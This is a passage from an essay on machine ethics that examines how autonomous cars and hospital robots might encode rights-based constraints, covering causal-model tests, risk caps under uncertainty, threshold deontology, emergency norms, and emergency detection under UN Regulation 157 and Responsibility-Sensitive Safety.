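Checking the condition about intentions requires access to a system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with the doctrine. They accept that a checker can't verify a black box, which would rule out checking many neural networks. A designer who only wants to protect potential victims could drop the condition, since a pedestrian is no better off if the car that hits him had good intentions.

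### Running the organ case

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent) is a software library that checks ethical principles against a causal model of a situation. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) sets out HERA's version of double effect, in which no harmful consequence may cause a beneficial one and the total value of the consequences must be positive. One thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

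*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) adds a Kantian test to HERA. An action uses a person as a means if the action or one of its consequences both affects that person and causes one of the action's goals. It treats a person as an end if at least one goal benefits them and none harms them. The test forbids any action that uses someone as a means without also treating them as an end.

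They applied this to a trolley case and not to forced organ donation, but the hospital needs only a short model:

- If the robot operates, it removes Billy's organs.
- If it removes his organs, Billy dies.
- If it removes his organs, the five patients survive.
- The goal of operating is that the five survive.

Suppose the designer records the loss of Billy's organs as a harm to him. The patients would die without the organs, so removing the organs is a cause of the goal, which is the patients' survival, and the robot is using Billy as a means. None of the robot's goals benefits Billy, so the program forbids the operation.

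Now suppose the designer records only Billy's death as a harm to him. To test whether his death causes the goal, the program changes only that fact. In the resulting scenario, Billy is alive, the robot still has his organs, and the patients survive. The program therefore classifies his death as a side effect, as Foot's cave explorers did to excuse a killing, and permits the operation. HERA's double-effect conditions have the same weakness if the designer gives a negative value only to the death.

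Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test blocks this excuse, because deleting Billy also deletes his organs. But the test can go wrong when the same person is both harmed and helped. In the earlier example of Bob, whose car steers into a fence to save him from a worse crash, deleting Bob removes both his injury and his survival, so the injury seems to count as a means. Lindner and Bentzen's test handles this better. It permits amputating a man's leg to save his life, because the goal benefits him.

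Their test gives odd results in other cases. It forbids a man from giving Alice flowers in order to please Celia, unless Alice's happiness is also one of his goals. The model does not represent consent, so it treats a volunteer who gives a kidney to a stranger much like Billy, unless the designer counts the volunteer's wishes among the goals. The test also permits making the gas in Foot's hospital, because the sixth patient's death helps no one. Lindner and Bentzen offer a stricter reading that covers everyone affected by a direct consequence. It would forbid making the gas, but it also forbids switching the trolley.

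Another limitation, according to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), is that people have to build HERA's causal models beforehand, and the machine can't revise them when circumstances change. This may be tolerable in an operating theatre, where designers can model a few forbidden procedures and have colleagues check the models. It is much less tolerable in a car that meets a new arrangement of people every few seconds.

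### How much risk is too much?

The tests so far assume that the effects of each action are known in advance. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their test can't handle uncertainty. Uncertainty is a problem for any approach that treats rights as limits, because nearly everything a machine does has some chance of killing someone.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to apply an absolute ban when the facts are uncertain. If the ban covers any chance of a violation, nobody may drive, and surgeons may not take organs from the dead, because there is always a tiny chance that a doctor has wrongly declared a donor dead. If the ban covers only certain violations, it almost never applies. The third option is to apply the ban only above some level of risk.

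Any particular cap on risk looks arbitrary, but a worse problem is that small risks add up. Suppose a machine may take any action with at most a 1% chance of killing someone. If it takes ten independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The cap allows all ten actions, but it would forbid a single action with a 9.6% risk.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, turned this into an argument against absolute constraints. Two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop them only by shooting them. Under the constraint, the sniper may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose, but never one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the risk of killing an unaware skier is capped at 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware.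 The sniper may shoot either one, but may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one of them is unaware is 7.8%.

One reply is to judge each shot separately. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that the sniper might be able to kill both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single action above the cap, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

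Another reply is to apply the cap to the whole series of actions. Suppose each car journey has a one in a million chance of killing someone, and a city has a million journeys a day. The chance of at least one death each day is about 63%, so the city would have to ban driving. Huemer similarly argues that a large enough criminal justice system will almost certainly punish somebody innocent, even if every verdict is very reliable. If each agent instead has its own risk allowance, a jury that has already convicted one doubtful defendant would need stronger evidence against the next. A driverless car could likewise use up its allowance one day and have to stay parked the next.

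### A cap for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that a constraint should rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. On this view, the cap limits the risk to each person. Neither skier has more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so the sniper may shoot both. A city may allow driving as long as no resident faces too high a risk.

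Applying the limit to each person separately fits the idea that a right belongs to a particular person, but small risks to the same person can still add up. If a hospital robot gives a patient ten treatments, each with an independent 1% chance of killing her, her total risk is about 9.6%. A designer could cap the risk for her whole stay, but would then have to decide what the robot should do if she reaches the cap and still needs treatment.

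Huemer has a more serious objection. He imagines a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it would take. The cap on the risk of wrongly killing any one person is 10%.

| Tactic | Highest risk of wrongly killing any one person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
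| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If a machine rules out every option that exceeds the cap and then minimises expected harm among the rest, it rejects the first tactic and bombs the building. If it couldn't bomb the building, the same rule would lead it to destroy a city. Minimising expected harm can't correct this, because the cap has already ruled out the least harmful option. A machine with a per-person cap therefore also needs some limit on total harm.

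### Putting the constraint back into the sum

Huemer's own solution is to give the constraint a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of a violation. If killing one person counts as much as failing to save 1,000, a 1% chance of killing someone counts as much as failing to save ten. The constraint's force then rises gradually with the risk, but this approach is close to the harm-averse sum from the last section, and enough patients would again outweigh Billy.

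The philosopher Seth Lazar also looked for an answer in decision theory. His paper *In dubious battle* rejects a fixed threshold and considers fitting a theory of rights into the theory of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later proposal by Lazar and Lee-Stronach that keeps the constraint absolute by capping the benefits. For example, saving lives might never be worth more than 100 units, however many people survive, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. No number of patients could then justify an act certain to kill Billy, but a large enough number could justify an act with a just under 10% risk of killing him.

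For example, suppose that saving *n* lives is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 10) and killing someone counts as −1,000. Saving five people is then worth about 33, which justifies a risk of up to 3.3% of killing someone. An ambulance journey that saves one patient is worth about 9, and a one in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian subtracts only 0.1, so the ambulance should go.

The skiers' problem returns when a city judges the service as a whole. Over 10,000 such journeys, the service would save 10,000 patients and, on average, kill one pedestrian. The benefit is still below 100 and the expected harm is 1,000, so under this scoring the city should close the service, even though each journey looked clearly justified.

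A designer might try to avoid these difficulties by ignoring very small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this has a serious drawback, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a car ignores anything with a probability below one in 1,000. It would take into account a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian. But if the software divides that chance into twenty different ways of hitting him, each with a probability of one in 2,000, it ignores them all.

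The most workable compromise is probably to rule out plans that need a victim and to judge ordinary accidental risks by expected harm. A surgical robot would exclude from the start any plan to kill a patient for organs, while a self-driving car would weigh the small dangers of each manoeuvre. The robot would still need a cap on the chance that a supposedly dead donor was alive, but this risk would add up much more slowly than a car's collision risk because it would arise far less often.

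### When every option violates a right

If all eight people in the brake-failure case have a right that the car not kill them, the filter removes all three options, just as a broad ban on killing would. In answer set programming, the program would have no solution, so it would not select an option for the moving car.

The designer could tell the car to commit the fewest violations when every option violates a right. The car would then mount the pavement, as it would have done under the plain sum, because each death is one violation. In the hospital, the same fallback could lead the robot to kill Billy. If the designer has also given patients a right to treatment, refusing to operate violates five rights and killing Billy violates one. The filter removes both options, so the robot falls back on the one with fewer violations and kills him. To prevent this, the designer has to rank the rights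 and give up the weaker ones first.

Doing nothing is a reasonable fallback for the surgeon, who isn't yet a danger to anyone, but it is less reasonable for a moving car. Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, points out that a driver already has a legal duty to drive safely. If five people were stranded in her lane and she could safely change lanes, she couldn't excuse killing them by saying she had only kept going straight.

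Wright's own solution comes from Kant's distinction between duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. No individual has the authority to settle a dispute about everyone's rights by private judgment, so public law must settle it. Where the law has settled a person's rights, it takes priority over anyone's ethical opinion. A bystander must therefore not push a man off a footbridge to save five people, even if he sincerely believes it would be right, because the man has a legal right to his life, and the same reasoning protects Billy.

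The driver of a runaway trolley has conflicting legal duties. Wright allows that minimising violations is a rational fallback, but doubts that justice requires it, since the one person could still complain that he was sacrificed for the others. A legislature or court should settle the conflict, and different places may settle it differently, just as American states differ on whether an injured person who was partly at fault can recover damages. Some German statutes already try to set priorities for dangerous situations. On this view, the machine should follow a public rule that respects everyone's equality, and its manufacturer should not choose whom to sacrifice.

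This is a good answer to the question of who should decide. A public rule lets people object before anyone is in danger, and it stops manufacturers from competing to protect their customers by endangering everyone else. But this answer gives legislators little help with what to decide. Wright accepts that in a true dilemma there is no decisive reason for either choice, so legislators would still have to ask whether the number of lives saved matters and whether the person on the pavement has a stronger claim than the passengers.

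Wright's explanation of the footbridge case also depends on the duty to save the five being ethical and not legal. A surgeon usually has a legal duty to treat her patients, so the hospital case could become a conflict between legal duties as well. Wright could reply that the law has already settled the conflict, because any legitimate legal system would include a right not to be forced to die for others. That seems correct, but the protection then comes from the content of that right, and the explanation relies less on the distinction between law and ethics.

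Laws also have gaps. In one of Wright's examples, drivers must stop at stop signs and may not stop in front of military bases, and then an agency puts a stop sign in front of a base. Wright prefers a system of logic in which lawmakers explicitly revise their rules when such a conflict appears, leaving a clear record of the change. But they can do that only after someone notices the conflict. If a car's brakes fail in circumstances no legislator foresaw, the car still needs a default, and minimising violations would once again send it wherever the fewest people would die.

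## Does an emergency change what may be done to a person?

The limits in the last section applied at all times. But many people think a choice that would be seriously wrong on an ordinary day may be right in an emergency, when lives depend on the next few minutes. If so, a machine could respect rights most of the time and switch to adding up lives in an emergency.

Tanguay-Renaud (2009), in *Making Sense of ‘Public’ Emergencies*, defines emergencies as situations, often unforeseen, in which there is a risk of significant harm and someone must act urgently to avert or reduce it. Emergencies seem to change morality in two ways. They can require more of us, as when a passer-by has to wade into a pond to save a child, and they can permit more, as when a driver breaks the speed limit to get someone to hospital. But a duty to help doesn't include a permission to harm. If I must ruin my clothes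 to save a drowning child, it doesn't follow that I may drown somebody else to save her. Likewise, a surgeon's duty to save his patients doesn't by itself permit him to kill a visitor for his organs.

### Must we do more for people in an emergency?

*The ethics of emergencies* (Sterri and Moen, 2020) compares two chances to save a life at a cost of $3,000. In the first, adapted from Peter Singer's best-known example, you see a child drowning in a shallow pond, and saving her will ruin your clothes, phone and laptop. In the second, you could give $3,000 to a malaria charity, which would save one life on average. Most people think you must save the child but needn't give to the charity.

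Singer and Peter Unger think most people are wrong about the charity. They hold that the same norms always apply, and that an emergency only makes us notice a duty to help that we have all the time. Unger concludes that it is seriously wrong not to give away nearly everything we own.

Larry Temkin's Rolex example is awkward for the view that only the total number of lives saved matters. You are on your way to sell your Rolex, which will pay to save three children from malaria, when you see a child drowning. You have no time to take the watch off, and the water will ruin it. On that view, you should walk past the drowning child. Temkin, Frances Kamm and Jeremy Waldron hold instead that special norms apply in emergencies. Waldron bases the duty to help on something like proximity, because a person who is face to face with a victim would have to go out of his way not to help. But someone who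 saw the accident through a camera a thousand miles away, and could help just as easily, would seem to have the same duty, and emergency dispatchers are in roughly that position every day.

Sterri and Moen explain emergency norms as a kind of informal insurance. If thieves steal one car in a hundred each year and a car costs $10,000, a hundred owners can pay $100 each and replace the stolen one. Nobody insures against having a dirty car, because everyone would claim all the time and stop trying to keep their cars clean. We all benefit if bystanders will rescue us, and our premium is our willingness to rescue others. To avoid demanding too much of us, the scheme mainly covers needs that are serious, rare and unexpected. As with ordinary insurance, the test for a claim should be clear and hard to fake.

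A drowning child passes this test, but poverty doesn't, because it is constant and predictable, and people who rushed to meet every such need could do little else. Sterri and Moen think institutions usually deal with these needs better. The scheme also covers only getting people out of danger. If you find a chief executive with a broken leg, you may have to drive him to hospital, but you don't have to drive him to his board meeting, even if the meeting is more important.

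On this account, an emergency is, if anything, a reason not to add up lives, since the person with the Rolex must save the one child in front of him without stopping to work out that the watch could save three. Sterri and Moen argue that even a utilitarian has good reason to follow such a norm, because people tend to calculate in their own favour and a rescue scheme would collapse if everyone could use calculations to excuse themselves from it. They allow an exception when the numbers are large enough, such as letting one child drown to save a thousand people far away.

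### Are the five patients in an emergency?

Letting a machine add up lives only in emergencies doesn't protect Billy. The five patients' situation is as much an emergency under Tanguay-Renaud's definition as that of the pedestrians in front of the car, so the machine would kill Billy unless something else forbade it.

The overall shortage of organs doesn't seem to be an emergency. Hospitals know that some patients will need transplants every year, so on Sterri and Moen's account the need looks like one for institutions, such as donor registers, to meet. But some patients may need organs because of an emergency. Suppose an explosion at a factory destroys one worker's heart, another's liver, a third's lungs, and the kidneys of two more. Their need is serious, rare and unexpected, yet killing Billy for them would be no more acceptable than killing him for five people who had been on a waiting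 list for years.

The reply also relies on an account of what rescuers owe victims. Whether the five can claim on the insurance doesn't settle whether somebody may harm Billy to meet that claim.

### Supreme emergencies

The political theorist Michael Walzer defines an emergency much more narrowly. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, finds two definitions in his work. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, a supreme emergency is a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. In a later essay, it exists when "our deepest values and our collective survival are in imminent danger". Walzer's main example is Britain in 1940, when he thinks, with some hesitation, that the Nazi threat justified bombing German cities and deliberately killing civilians. In such a case, he writes, "a certain kind of utilitarianism reimposes itself". He holds that the victims' rights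 still count, so the people who override them are guilty even though they do what they should.

Letting five dying patients or five pedestrians in the road die wouldn't threaten the survival of a community. Billy would therefore be safe under Walzer's doctrine, but the doctrine also wouldn't permit the car to add up lives. The designer would still need Foot's or Thomson's arguments to justify turning the car.

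Walzer also gives this permission only to governments. According to Tanguay-Renaud, Walzer thinks an individual must accept death rather than kill an innocent person, but a government must protect its community even if only an immoral act can do so. On this view, a manufacturer may never program its cars to kill innocent people, even in a supreme emergency, but a state might be allowed to program its own machines to do so.

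Tanguay-Renaud doubts that this difference makes sense. Citizens can't hand their government a right to kill innocent people if they never had one. And if the survival of the community matters enough to override everything else, anyone able to defend it would seem justified in doing so. These are good objections, and it would matter little to a machine's victims whether the state or a company owned it.

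Sandin also objects that Walzer's emphasis on communities seems to favour saving a small community even when the only way to do so kills far more people, scattered so thinly around the world that no other community is in danger. Walzer gives the community a value beyond that of its members, so a supreme emergency doesn't simply bring back the rule that saves the most lives.

The philosopher Brian Orend denies that an emergency gives anyone special permission. He thinks every option in a supreme emergency is morally wrong, and that people will fight to survive anyway because of instinct. He offers them rules for doing so prudently, such as acting only as a last resort and announcing publicly what they intend to do. Sandin replies that these are really moral rules, since acting in secret is often more effective. Orend's view helps even less with a machine, which has no survival instinct unless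 somebody gives it one, and whose designers would still have to decide which wrong it should commit.

### What changes at the thousandth life?

Threshold deontology generalises Walzer's idea. It treats rights as what Brink calls moderate constraints, which hold until respecting them would allow more than a certain amount of harm. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) describes the version that Michael Moore defended in 1989, in which one may, and perhaps must, kill or torture an innocent person once this would save enough others.

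Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and doctors could kill Billy to make a serum that would cure everyone with a fatal infection. If 999 people are infected, the doctors must leave Billy alone, and 999 people die. If one more person falls ill, they may kill Billy, and only he dies. The thousandth infection therefore reduces the number of deaths by 998. It is also hard to see why one more infection should make it permissible to kill Billy, since nobody thinks it would be right to kill him to save one person.

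Larry Alexander mainly objects that nothing explains why the threshold should be 1,000 rather than 900 or 2,000. A defender could point out that we accept arbitrary lines elsewhere, such as a voting age of 18. But little is lost if someone has to wait another year to vote, whereas moving this threshold by one can determine whether 999 people die or Billy does. People can leave the threshold vague and argue about cases near it, but a programmer has to settle what the software will do when 999 people are infected.

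A threshold also creates a strange incentive to endanger more people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* entry reports Alexander's point that, if the number in danger is one short of the threshold, endangering one more person may become permissible. With 999 people infected, a doctor could infect a colleague to reach 1,000, kill Billy, and cure the colleague along with everyone else. The designer could refuse to count anyone endangered for this purpose. But then the machine would need data on how each victim was infected, and it could treat two groups of 1,000 dying people differently.

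It is also unclear how to reason above the threshold. Suppose 1,005 people are infected and Billy's serum can cure only 1,000 of them. Killing a second man would save the other five. The doctors should kill him too if they only need to add up lives once the threshold is passed, but not if each killing must save 1,000 people by itself. The second reading seems much better, because the size of a disaster shouldn't leave everyone caught up in it with less protection against being killed.

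Some threshold deontologists use a sliding scale, so that it takes fewer lives to justify a smaller wrong. If killing someone is justified only by saving 1,000 lives, an injury a tenth as bad might be justified by saving 100. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but it closely resembles a sum in which harms the machine causes count 1,000 times as much as harms it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an argument that the two are equivalent. If that argument is right, the threshold is a form of the finite harm aversion discussed earlier, with a higher weight on harms the machine causes.

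*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd, answers the charge that thresholds are an artificial addition to the theory. It argues that the most stringent obligation wins both below and above the threshold. At 1,000 lives, the duty to save people has become more stringent than the duty not to kill Billy. This explains why there might be a threshold, but the designer still has to guess where it is.

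### An argument from the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted a more direct argument for maximising total well-being. In *Return to Status Quo Ante*, Rainey and Giubilini (2020) say that in normal times we can balance total well-being against liberty, privacy and fairness. In a pandemic, they argue, free movement would cause so many deaths that this balancing no longer works, and we need a single principle to set priorities. They propose maximising expected utility, mainly by saving lives and keeping hospitals running. They conclude that an emergency "removes one of the common objections to utilitarianism", that it would sacrifice individual rights for a better total.

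Their argument depends on ranking the right to life first, then basic healthcare, with freedom of movement and privacy lower down. They choose this order because people need to be alive and reasonably healthy to enjoy their other freedoms. They also require governments to use the least restrictive measure that will work, and to plan from the start how to restore the rights they suspend.

This is a plausible defence of a lockdown, which restricts people's movement to save lives. It doesn't justify killing Billy, because his life ranks exactly as high as each of the patients' lives. Suspended rights must also be restored, which is possible after a lockdown but not after killing Billy. Rainey and Giubilini's remark about utilitarianism is therefore much broader than their argument supports. An emergency weakens the objection when the rights at stake rank below life, but the hospital case is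 about the right to life itself.

### Property and movement, but not the body?

A designer could build this ranking into the machine. In an emergency, the machine could then override people's rights over their property and movements, but not over their bodies.

Joel Feinberg's 1978 essay "Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life" describes a backpacker caught in the mountains by a sudden blizzard. He breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought this was plainly justified. But the owner still has his rights during the emergency, so the hiker owes him compensation.

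Compensation may explain why bodies are different from property. In one of Unger's cases, you can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting it into your uninsured Bugatti, which you spent your life savings on. Sterri and Moen think emergency norms might reasonably demand even this, because the community could pay you back. They treat the loss of a limb differently, since no payment can make up for it. No payment could make up for the loss of Billy's heart either.

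However, the line between property and the body isn't quite the right one. Suppose a diabetic hiker finds the cabin owner's last dose of insulin. If taking it would kill the owner, the hiker may not take it, even though it is property. On the other hand, a person soon replaces half a litre of blood. If what matters is whether somebody can make good the loss, a hospital could perhaps take blood by force in an emergency and pay for it later. Many people would find that disturbing, and a strict rule about bodies would forbid it.

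Sandin describes a harder case, the Flu Bug Hatchery. Some poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that a new and deadly flu virus is emerging among them. They know nothing about it, and there is no time to explain. Unless somebody stops the virus, it will nearly wipe out our own community. The only way to stop it is to do something normally forbidden, such as isolating the farmers or forcing them to take drugs with gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects.

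A rule that protects bodies but not movement allows isolation and forbids the drugs. That is sensible if isolation would work. If only the drugs would work, an enormous number of people would die under the rule. Some people would then want to make an exception, and they could distinguish the farmers from Billy. The danger comes from the farmers' bodies and the drugs are meant to remove it, whereas Billy threatens nobody and the surgeon wants to use parts of his body. Sandin concludes that we should be extremely wary of appeals to supreme emergency.

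What a machine may do on the road depends on what protecting the body means. A ban on causing serious bodily injury would rule out every option in the brake-failure case, just as a broad ban on killing did. A ban on using a person's body as a means gives the two verdicts most people want, but this is the same ban as in the last section, and it applies whether or not there is an emergency.

An emergency can still justify damaging or using someone's property, because the owner can be repaid. A car whose brakes have failed may smash through a garden fence, and an ambulance may block a private drive. Machines could follow a rule like that without much controversy, but it wouldn't let them choose who dies.

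### Does time pressure favour adding up?

The argument for switching to a sum has so far assumed that the machine can calculate the sum reliably. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that machines are often least able to do this when time is short. Like Roff, they point out that working out consequences can take a lot of computation, and they assume that a simple rule takes much less. They would therefore give a machine's forecasts of consequences less weight when it is short of time.

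Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. FROBO can fight only one of two fires. The room on the left contains scarce insulin, without which many diabetics may die if the blockade continues. The room on the right contains an unconscious patient, who will certainly die if the robot doesn't go in. After a quick calculation, FROBO predicts that the blockade will last and that saving the insulin will save more lives. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end fairly soon. FROBO also has a rule to fight fires in rooms where someone is in immediate danger, which means going to the patient whether or not the blockade lasts.

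Szabo and Modgil combine the two approaches by giving each a weight based on how many people support it. Utilitarianism starts with 0.6 and the rule with 0.4. They rate the reliability of the utilitarian forecast for the insulin room at 0.1. In one of their methods, an approach's weight can't exceed its reliability, so utilitarianism falls to 0.1 for that room while the rule stays at 0.4. Scaling these to add to 1 gives 0.2 and 0.8. The weights for the patient's room don't change, because the robot can easily predict the outcome there.

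| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Rule's score | 0 | 3 |
| Total with the original weights | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total with the adjusted weights | 0.2 | 1.2 |

FROBO saves the patient, but the table shows that it would have done so with the original weights too. The adjustment changes the decision only if the rule's score for saving the patient is between 0.5 and 1.5. If that score were 1, for example, the original totals would be 0.6 for the insulin and 0.4 for the patient, and the adjusted totals would be 0.2 and 0.4.

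The method can also choose an option that every theory scores lower. In another version of the case by Szabo and Modgil, FROBO consults two theories. One scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, while the other scores them at 4 and 3. After the adjustment, the theories' weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin but about 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient. The totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and think it is acceptable. It looks more like a fault in the method. The patient wins only because the theory with the higher scores gets more weight in his room. If the robot used the same weights for both rooms, the insulin would always lead by exactly 1.

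An expected-harm rule already takes ordinary uncertainty into account. Suppose the insulin would save 40 diabetics if the blockade continued and nobody if it ended. By this rule, FROBO should keep the insulin for them unless the chance of the blockade continuing is below 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Uncertainty about the blockade therefore does not by itself justify saving the patient. Szabo and Modgil's argument is more convincing as a warning that the probability may be badly wrong. Sandin makes a similar point about supreme emergencies, which tend to be so urgent and chaotic that people are worse than usual at judging the results of their actions.

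How much this matters depends on how far ahead the machine must predict. The patient will die in the fire within minutes, whereas the diabetics' lives depend on negotiations between governments. A car predicting a collision two seconds away is closer to the fire case. Time pressure is therefore a good reason to ignore remote and speculative benefits, but a weaker reason to stop counting the people directly in front of the car. This reasoning gives Billy little protection, because a transplant surgeon may be quite confident that the five patients will live.

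Emergencies can make rules less reliable too. Szabo and Modgil suggest giving rules less weight in situations the rule-makers didn't foresee. A ban on vehicles in a park shouldn't keep out an ambulance, and a robot that must never let anyone be injured might stop a passer-by from cutting open a choking person's windpipe to help him breathe. Many emergencies are both urgent and unfamiliar, so there may be reason to distrust both the forecast and the rule. For more familiar emergencies, designers can compare the likely results in advance and give the machine a simple procedure like the one START gives rescuers.

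## How could a machine tell that an emergency obtains?

A simple emergency procedure helps only if the machine starts it at the right moment and stops it afterwards. A part of the system called the emergency monitor decides when to do each. It has to detect an emergency state, meaning a condition of serious and imminent harm that urgent action can avert or reduce.

This wording closely follows Tanguay-Renaud's definition, and the philosopher Sorell gives nearly the same one in *Emergencies and Politics*. People can use such definitions because they have a rough sense of what counts as great harm and quick action. Before a program can use them, somebody has to choose numbers for how great the harm and how quick the action must be.

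### A test that a program could run

A designer could turn the definition into six conditions:

1. If nothing changes, the expected harm is above a set level.
2. The time left to act is below a set level.
3. At least one available action would avert or reduce the harm.
4. No ordinary action would do enough.
5. The machine is confident enough that all of this is true.
6. The state ends when any of these stops being true, or when a fixed period runs out.

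The second condition refers to the time left to act because the time until the harm can be misleading. *Basic Challenges for Governance in Emergencies* (Tanguay-Renaud, 2013) mentions early Canadian settlers, who had to store food in summer, months before the danger arrived, to survive the winter. For a machine, the time left is how long it can wait before the remedy would come too late. If a patient will die in thirty minutes without a drug that takes twenty minutes to work, a hospital robot has ten minutes to give it.

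The third condition excludes disasters that nobody can do anything about. A casualty whom no treatment could save is a tragedy, but rescuers have no reason to act urgently on his behalf.

| Condition | What a machine can estimate | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Speeds, distances, number of people at risk | How much harm is enough |
| Little time | Time until the harm, time the remedy takes | How little time is enough |
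| A remedy | Which actions are possible and what they would do | Which actions count as available |
| No ordinary action | What gentle braking or routine treatment would achieve | Which actions count as ordinary |
| Confidence | How often the monitor has been right before | How many false alarms to accept |
| An end | Whether the danger has passed | Who may extend the state |

"Ordinary" is the hardest word to program because it already contains a judgment about what a machine may do. A car can mount the pavement about as easily as it can brake, so no physical difference makes braking ordinary and mounting the pavement exceptional. We call mounting the pavement exceptional because people are entitled to expect cars to stay off it.

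The word "available" can hide the same judgment. In the hospital case, five patients will soon die and no routine treatment will save them. If killing Billy is on the list of available actions, the hospital is in an emergency state, but that doesn't show that the surgeon is permitted to operate. If the designer has left it off and there is no other remedy, the monitor reports no emergency, which is odd because five people are dying.

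It seems better for the monitor to report only the danger and for another part of the program to determine what an emergency permits. "Available" can then mean physically possible, and "ordinary" can refer to a list the designer publishes.

### Defining an emergency by the brakes

A narrow version of this test is already in force. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without help from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic with a physical barrier. The rules took effect in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties.

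The regulation defines an "imminent collision risk" as a situation or event that leads to a collision which braking at less than 5 m/s² (metres per second, every second) can't avoid. To apply this to a stationary obstacle, a car needs only its speed *v* and the distance *d*. The constant braking that would stop it just in time is

a = v² / (2d)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) must brake at about 4.4 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 45 metres away, which is not an imminent collision risk, but at about 5.7 m/s² if the obstacle is 35 metres away, which is. The threshold is exactly 40 metres, where the car must brake at 5 m/s². Small delays matter near that distance. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, a car 45 metres away travels five metres before it starts to slow, which brings it to the threshold.

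A fixed time limit would work less well, because the time to collision at which the required braking reaches 5 m/s² depends on speed. It is one second at 36 km/h, two at 72 km/h and about 3.6 at 130 km/h. A monitor that sounded the alarm two seconds before any collision would be early in slow traffic and too late on a fast road.

Most of the six conditions have a counterpart in the regulation. The ordinary action is braking below 5 m/s², and the remedy is an emergency manoeuvre, which may use the brakes' full force or steer around the obstacle. The system must continue the manoeuvre until the collision risk has disappeared or the driver has switched the system off. However, the definition sets no minimum severity, so a collision with a fallen load counts as much as one with a motorcyclist. It also sets no minimum confidence level for the system.

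Regulation 157's threshold of 5 m/s² is a convention. An earlier European rule on automatic braking, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012*, starts the "emergency braking phase" when the system demands at least 4 m/s². A car that brakes at 4.4 m/s² to stop within 45 metres would be in an emergency under that rule, but not under Regulation 157. The difference matters little, since the car will stop in time under either rule.

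The test works well partly because it permits little. An automated lane keeping system that detects an imminent collision risk may brake hard. It may cross into another lane only if that is at least as safe as braking, and it must not hit anyone there. Detecting an emergency takes away no one's rights, so a mistaken alarm does limited damage. Sorell says that societies "domesticate" familiar emergencies by developing routines to contain them, such as fire drills and ambulance procedures, and emergency braking is another such routine.

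Sorell adds that an emergency someone negligently allowed to develop excuses less wrongdoing than one nobody could have avoided. A small rule in Regulation 157 has a similar effect. If the danger was within range of the car's sensors before it became imminent, the system should aim to avoid swerving out of its lane, presumably because it should have braked earlier.

Building the general principle into the monitor would be a mistake. If a car's brakes fail because the manufacturer ignored a known defect, the pedestrians ahead are in as much danger as if the failure were bad luck. The manufacturer's fault is a reason to hold it liable afterwards, but the car should still do just as much to protect the pedestrians.

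### A rule that reacts earlier

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving, usually signals danger well before a collision is imminent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, starts from the observation that no car can guarantee its own safety, since a car surrounded by other vehicles can't prevent all of them from hitting it. If drivers had to prepare for the worst that everyone else might do, nobody could drive. The model therefore interprets the legal duty of care precisely, using reasonable assumptions about other road users.

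For a car following another in the same lane, the safe gap is the distance the rear car would travel if it responded late and braked moderately, minus the distance the front car would travel if it braked as hard as it could. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s². The front car may brake at 8 m/s². The rear car would cover 10.25 metres while responding and 44.1 while braking, and the front car would cover 25, so the safe gap is about 29 metres.

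If the two cars are 25 metres apart, they are too close under RSS, because the rule is based on what would happen if the front car suddenly braked. Under Regulation 157 there is no imminent collision risk, because the cars are travelling at the same speed and the gap isn't shrinking.

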